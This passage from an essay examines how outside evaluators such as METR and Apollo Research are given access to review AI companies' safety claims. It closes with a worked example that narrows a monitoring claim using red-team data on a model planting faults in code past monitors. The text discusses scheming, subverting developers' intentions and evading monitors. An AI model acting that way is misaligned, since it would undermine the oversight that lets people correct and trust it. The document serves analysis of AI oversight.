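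Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the more generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

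Anthropic has two tiers of outside evaluators below its top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. A reader who learns that "an outside evaluator" reviewed a claim should check which tier the evaluator was in, because Anthropic could have stopped one in the lowest tier from publishing an unfavourable review.

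Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiner and can be punished by the body the examiner works for. Donations fund METR, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations, which helps its independence, but the companies it assesses do give it access and free use of models. An evaluator that needs continued access has some reason to avoid offending a company, although METR's November review shows that it is willing to disagree with one.

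Redactions are also a problem, even without a veto. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project from the embedded scheme, METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That argument is reasonable for evidence about the speed of research, but it would be weaker for evidence that a monitor had failed, which would help rivals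 much less.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". The terms OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, gave them less. The announcement named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo, which studies scheming, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess whether:

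- training gave models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's intentions;
- demanding tests can make them do so;
- they have tried to do so during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The last is the closest to a control claim, because it concerns whether OpenAI would notice a model working against it.

Apollo received less access than its principles call for. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment needs the access of an employee, including records that a developer might prefer to hide. Apollo also argues that evaluation awareness makes deeper access necessary. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that, in the pilot, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because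 it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee says a monitor was off for a week, but the records don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can tell the public that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the employee said.

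| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of risk staff | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
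| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

METR's first OpenAI assessment covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand their models, so its work is closer to technical assistance than an audit.

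Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots, and she criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

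Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap for control claims, since safeguards failed in 2026 largely because companies hadn't switched them on or didn't act on their warnings. A reviewer who studies only models and test results could miss both problems.

Reviewers need time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral critic, but these limits on the investigation are documented.

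A company can turn outside review into a formality by choosing a narrow question, waiting for a favourable answer and calling the whole model "independently assessed". Delaying publication can have a similar effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole criminals could use, but if the company replaces the model before they publish, readers will learn about the problem too late for it to affect any decision.

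### What companies have to do

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Because the accord is voluntary, OpenAI could largely decide for itself what kind of assessment was good enough, as the difference between Altman's promise in September and the terms in November shows.

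Laws already in force, such as California's SB 53, require disclosure. Companies such as OpenAI publish frameworks to meet these laws, but outsiders can check a company's conduct against its framework only if they have evidence of that conduct.

Courts may provide a check. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest this allegation. But a company can't choose its judge, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over documents that it wouldn't show an assessor it had invited.

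### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a company writes in its risk report that "monitoring makes internal use of this model safe". The model, Model A, writes code for internal tools. A red team used six strategies in 600 attempts to plant serious faults in that code, and the monitor and human reviewers missed 12. The measured miss rate is 2%, with an upper limit of about 3.2% at 95% confidence if the attempts were independent. In practice drills, staff cut off the model's access within an hour of an alert.

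This is decent evidence, but for a much smaller claim. The company tested one kind of sabotage, while "internal use" could include safety research or work on live systems. It also tested human reviewers along with the monitor, so it can't give the monitor all the credit. A claim that the evidence could support is:

> If Model A, version 3, tries to plant a serious fault in our internal tools using one of the six strategies we tested, monitoring and human review together should stop at least 96% of attempts. This applies only while the model has no access to live systems.

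The company would publish the terms below with the claim.

| Check | Terms |
|---|---|
| Limits | The claim doesn't cover leaks, sabotaged research or attacks spread over several sessions |
| Expiry | It ends on 31 March, or as soon as the model, monitor, review process, tasks or access change |
| Defeaters | The model may know a seventh strategy; the 600 attempts may have been too similar; reviewers knew a test was under way and may have been unusually alert |
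| Response | After one confirmed attempt, staff end the model's access within an hour and recheck all its code since the last outside audit; they restore access only after a new test with new attacks |
| Outside review | Reviewers choose which records to inspect, interview staff privately and publish their conclusions without the company's approval |

The total risk can be higher than the 4% that the 96% figure suggests, because the model might use an untested strategy. If there is a 10% chance that it would use one that works half the time, an attempt has about an 8% chance of succeeding (0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 50%). That may be acceptable if the company could repair the resulting fault in a few days, but it would be far too high if the fault could shut down a hospital.

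The company could easily test one of the defeaters by planting faults on ordinary working days without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers missed 10% of the planted faults instead of 2%, the company would have to withdraw the claim. If a manager wanted to give Model A access to live systems in February, the company would need to run a new test first, because the change would end the existing claim.
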